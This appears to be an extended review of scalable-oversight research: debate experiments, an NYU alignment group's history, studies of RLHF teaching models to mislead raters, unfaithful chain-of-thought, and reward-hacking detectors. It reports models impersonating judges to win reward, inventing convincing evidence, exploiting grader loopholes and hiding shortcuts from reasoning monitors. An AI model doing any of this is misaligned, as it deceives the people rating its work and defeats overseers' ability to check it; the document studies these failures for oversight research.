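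For each of the debater's turns, Arnesen and colleagues sampled two speeches for the same side. They played out the rest of the debate from each and used the judge's average final confidence in that side as the speech's reward, r. They did not use the correct answers to train the debater. Training aimed for the model to prefer the first speech with probability σ(7(r₁ − r₂)). Rewards of 0.70 and 0.50 give a target of about 80%, while rewards of 0.52 and 0.50 give about 53%, so a trivial difference hardly affects the model. The method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which normally records only which speech had the higher reward.

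The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

The more revealing result comes from two extra baselines. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

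| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, then an average of the two verdicts | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, though neither has seen the other's case | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, and each has read the other's opening | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points came from seeing both sides argued, without any refutation. The judge was as accurate after one round of debate, when refutation was impossible, as after two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either their debaters refuted badly or the judge ignored the refutations. The other two points may not come from refutation either, since the consultants had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent and the debaters had trained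 against one.

That difference in training seems to have mattered. By the end, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotes in their second speech repeated quotes from the first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned one judge's quirks. An opponent may therefore help by making empty persuasion less likely to win during training, even if the judge ignores the rebuttals.

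### Gaps in knowledge

Hiding a story from the judge gives debaters better access to evidence, but not better understanding. Five researchers who worked on the 2023 debate paper also worked on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that offers a more realistic expertise gap. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes its Diamond subset as graduate-level reasoning that resists surface-level retrieval, so a layperson can't simply look up the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) counts such questions among the tasks at which both frontier and open-weight models now succeed, so the remaining gap is between those models and ordinary people.

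Elasky and colleagues work outside NYU but built on Arnesen's code. In their experiments, no information is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy of that model agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, as Roger had recommended, so no model has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

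Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 weighs correct and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions accepted as correct) fell by 7 to 10 points.

Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own verification in 67–82% of those reached without a critic but only 16–31% of those reached with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three in which debate helped also involved the most capable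 models.

Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases. This fits the NYU result, but Elasky's critics could agree with the solution, so these debates were less adversarial than those Irving, Christiano and Amodei had in mind.

People have also judged debates in which no text was hidden from them. Michael and colleagues had warned that their judges began with no strong opinions. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited judges who often began with wrong ones. The 507 participants considered claims about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to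 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

The improvement is real but less impressive than it sounds, because the final figure is not far above guessing and the consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, too few for a nine-point difference in final accuracy to be statistically significant. Results with AI judges were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

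### Newer training experiments

Most of these studies measure whether debate helps a judge. A developer would care more about whether a model trained through debate gives better answers. Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), co-written by Jacob Pfau, the early member of the NYU group. Instead of training a model, which would have taken more compute, the team sampled many solutions and critiques and kept those that did best with a weak judge. Choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone sometimes made them worse, because the judge rated convincing mistakes highly. Adding a critic usually prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques brought no clear further gain, and a rebuttal round helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions.

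Google DeepMind did the full training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%.

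The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the stability depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge.

They also found the best evidence so far that rebuttals can matter. With the ordinary judge, letting the solver answer the critic made no difference. They then weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this weaker judge, the critic regularly invented quotes and the judge often accepted them. Adding a rebuttal round made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the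 ordinary judge, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

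## Misleading explanations, misled evaluators and the group's leadership, 2023 to 2026

A supervisor who cannot check a model's answer might read the reasoning that the model writes out before answering. In 2023 Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Bowman, a team with members at both NYU and Anthropic, found that this reasoning can leave out what actually changed the answer. They added hints to questions, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning made no reference to them, according to Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*

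Mehta ran a similar test on eleven newer models in December 2025, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, with rates of 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none. The other 79.3% of trials include those where the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it, so that figure overstates how often a hint influenced an answer without being mentioned.

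Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what tests of this kind show. They argue that a written explanation has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They repeated the usual test on three small models and got similar results to earlier work. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the models in those settings had been relying on their written reasoning even though it never mentioned the hint.

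They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated how often at least one of several responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Google's gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% with sixteen responses. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra responses hardly helped when the hint was a metadata tag or a visual mark.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful seems right, but it does not help a supervisor much. A model that mentions the hint in 10% of its responses has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen responses (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A supervisor normally reads only one response, which would omit the hint 90% of the time.

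### Training a model on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied whether ordinary training makes models better at fooling the people who rate them. The nine researchers came from Tsinghua University, Berkeley, Anthropic, NYU and George Washington University. He He was affiliated with NYU, and Bowman with both NYU and Anthropic.

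The study separates three rewards that discussions of RLHF often run together.

| Reward | On QuALITY | On programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The answer matches the answer key | The program passes all the unit tests, 34 on average |
| Human approval | A rater with 3 minutes thinks the answer is right | A rater with 10 minutes thinks the program is right |
| Training proxy | The score from a reward model trained on human judgements | The program passes the two simplest unit tests |

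Developers want the first, usually measure the second and train on the third.

Wen and colleagues began with two 7-billion-parameter models. They used material from NYU's 2023 debates to teach one to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They taught the other to write Python programs. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on human judgements from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

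The raters were 35 freelancers for QuALITY and ten engineering and computer science students for programming. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The QuALITY raters could read the story, the programming raters could run the program on their own tests, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
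|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed after RLHF, but the false positive rate rose by about 24 points on QuALITY and 18 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. The QuALITY raters were poor judges even before RLHF. They were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between two options.

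The QuALITY model had invented evidence before training too, but its inventions became more convincing afterward. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments also no longer contained the contradictions that had made wrong answers easy to spot. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on running tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

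Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The researchers also tried a detector that had identified a deliberately backdoored model's bad outputs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

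### How far the result reaches

Models of 7 billion parameters are much smaller than those people use for difficult work, and a stronger model would be more likely to earn approval by being right. The time limits mattered too. QuALITY raters used all of their three minutes, and programming raters used more than nine of their ten. Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill, so the study cannot show to what extent more skilled raters would have resisted being misled.

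The two-test programming reward imitated the human raters fairly well. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, while the correlation between two people's verdicts was only 0.63. A company training a coding model would run far more tests, so the experiment is better evidence about tasks where a quick human check is the only check available.

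A more damaging criticism came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They had meant to build on the study, but noticed that the trained QuALITY model picked the same letter about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each story off so early that, in 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so wrong answers carried no penalty and the trained model could improve only by sounding more convincing.

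Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed around 50% in the original. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the original pattern was due partly to the missing text and partly to the older model or its prompt.

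The study's first author told them that the reward model was not given the story because judges in earlier debate experiments had not been given it either. But those judges had software that checked quotes, and in debates they also heard from an opposing debater. The original team also defended cutting off long inputs as common in training software, and described the flawed rewards as a deliberate part of the design. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which presents its method as standard RLHF and does not mention that the reward model lacked the story.

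Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward and used no human raters, so the finding that these models fooled people still stands. On QuALITY, though, that finding is weak evidence about scalable oversight, because the model had access to less of the story than its raters did. The programming result is less compromised, but about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a cap on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused raters.

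### Models as judges of their own writing

Two other NYU studies from 2024 looked at what happens when a language model replaces the human rater. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays over five rounds while a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored them and gave advice. The second copy's scores rose, while human readers' scores stalled and then dropped. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the gap between the scores was no longer significant when the two copies saw different amounts of the earlier conversation.

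Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those written by humans and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, each tended to prefer its own, and they cannot both have been right. As training made a model better at recognizing its own writing, this preference grew roughly linearly, which suggests but does not prove that recognition causes the favoritism. An AI judge may therefore be a poor check on another copy of itself.

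### Ties to Anthropic

Bowman is still on leave from NYU. On an older NYU page, Bowman reported mostly leading a research group at Anthropic, while still advising research at NYU but not taking new students. The Anthropic group now works on AI alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation, according to the *Sam Bowman* page from MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

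Others who worked with the group also moved to companies or were already there. Perez, Bowman and a third co-author of the 2024 RLHF study were at Anthropic by the time of the study. Michael later led the safety lab at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and now works on AI safety at Meta. Three of He He's doctoral students finished in 2024 and went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Shi Feng, a postdoctoral researcher under Bowman and He He who co-wrote all three 2024 studies above, stayed in academia as an assistant professor at George Washington University.

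The usual argument for such ties is that companies have models and computing power that universities lack. The 2022 sandwiching experiment fits this argument because it used Anthropic's own assistant, but it was an Anthropic project. The NYU-led studies mostly used models available to outsiders, such as GPT-4 and Llama. The more visible benefit for the NYU researchers was working with experienced co-authors.

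A group whose founder works at Anthropic is less independent and badly placed to act as an outside check on the company. There is little sign that this softened the group's findings. The RLHF study criticizes a technique that Anthropic used to train its own assistant, and a third of the study's authors worked there. But RLHF is common across the industry, so criticizing it does little harm to any one company. A conflict of interest could also affect which questions researchers choose, and that would not show up in their published results.

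The group has not depended on one company for money. Pan and colleagues credited Eric and Wendy Schmidt and earlier funders for supporting the self-refinement study, and NYU and Google Cloud for providing computing.

### Who leads the group now

On a personal website, Bowman describes leading the group "during 2022-24". A biography on the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page gives the same dates, and there Bowman also refers to the time "when I was active at NYU". But in a notice of 30 July, NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders. He He and Ren both teach computer science and data science.

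Bowman is a better authority on this role than the NYU notice, and both of Bowman's biographies describe it as past. The notice does not mention the leave or the job at Anthropic. It also lists He He as an assistant professor, while the MATS page lists He He as an associate professor, so at least one of them is out of date. Most likely, Bowman kept a formal place in the group because the NYU professorship continues, while He He and Ren run it day to day.

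The notice appeared because Microsoft had chosen the group for its External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities that study AI safety and security with the company's red team (the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses). Microsoft gave the group $25,000 with no restrictions on its use. At the minimum salary in the group's 2023 job advert, that would pay a postdoctoral researcher for a little over three months. NYU describes the alliance as a way to expand independent research and bring academics closer to industry. Those aims can conflict, but such a small, unrestricted gift gives Microsoft little leverage.

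### Detecting shortcuts that models do not mention

He He's interests now include scalable oversight, monitoring, safeguards and tests for dangerous capabilities. A project with LMU Munich returned to the problem of reasoning that hides its real basis. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit these loopholes while writing reasoning that looked normal.

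The team's detector, called TRACE, measures how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward, regardless of the reasoning's content. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer at each one and records the average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that copies the hidden answer and earns the reward 90% of the time, wherever its reasoning is cut off, would score 0.9. A model that solves the problem might succeed 10% of the time until the last tenth of its reasoning and always after that, for a score of 0.19. TRACE flags a response that scores higher than the model's average before training.

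In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. (F1 is high only if a detector catches most cheating and raises few false alarms.) In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

TRACE could wrongly flag a model that has become better at mathematics, since such a model may also need less reasoning. This did not happen in the experiments, where scores stayed flat for models trained without loopholes, but those models were small. The method also fails when a model skips the reasoning altogether, as the smallest one did in one of the programming tests.

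Researchers at Columbia University have since found that models can learn to hide shortcuts without any pressure to do so. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. One, for example, rewarded only answers that broke a stated word limit. The models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning about how to stay within it. Across all the tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning caught only 18% of the violations. These rewards were deliberately wrong. A real reward is more likely to be right most of the time, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

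One remedy, which Turpin and others proposed in 2025, is to rewrite a model's reasoning so that it mentions a hint's influence, then train the model on the rewritten version. This requires developers to know which hints to look for. Yan and Hewitt instead had a language model study high- and low-reward outputs, infer what the reward favored, and add a description of it to the prompt during training. Models trained this way often stated the real goal in their reasoning, and the monitor's scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.
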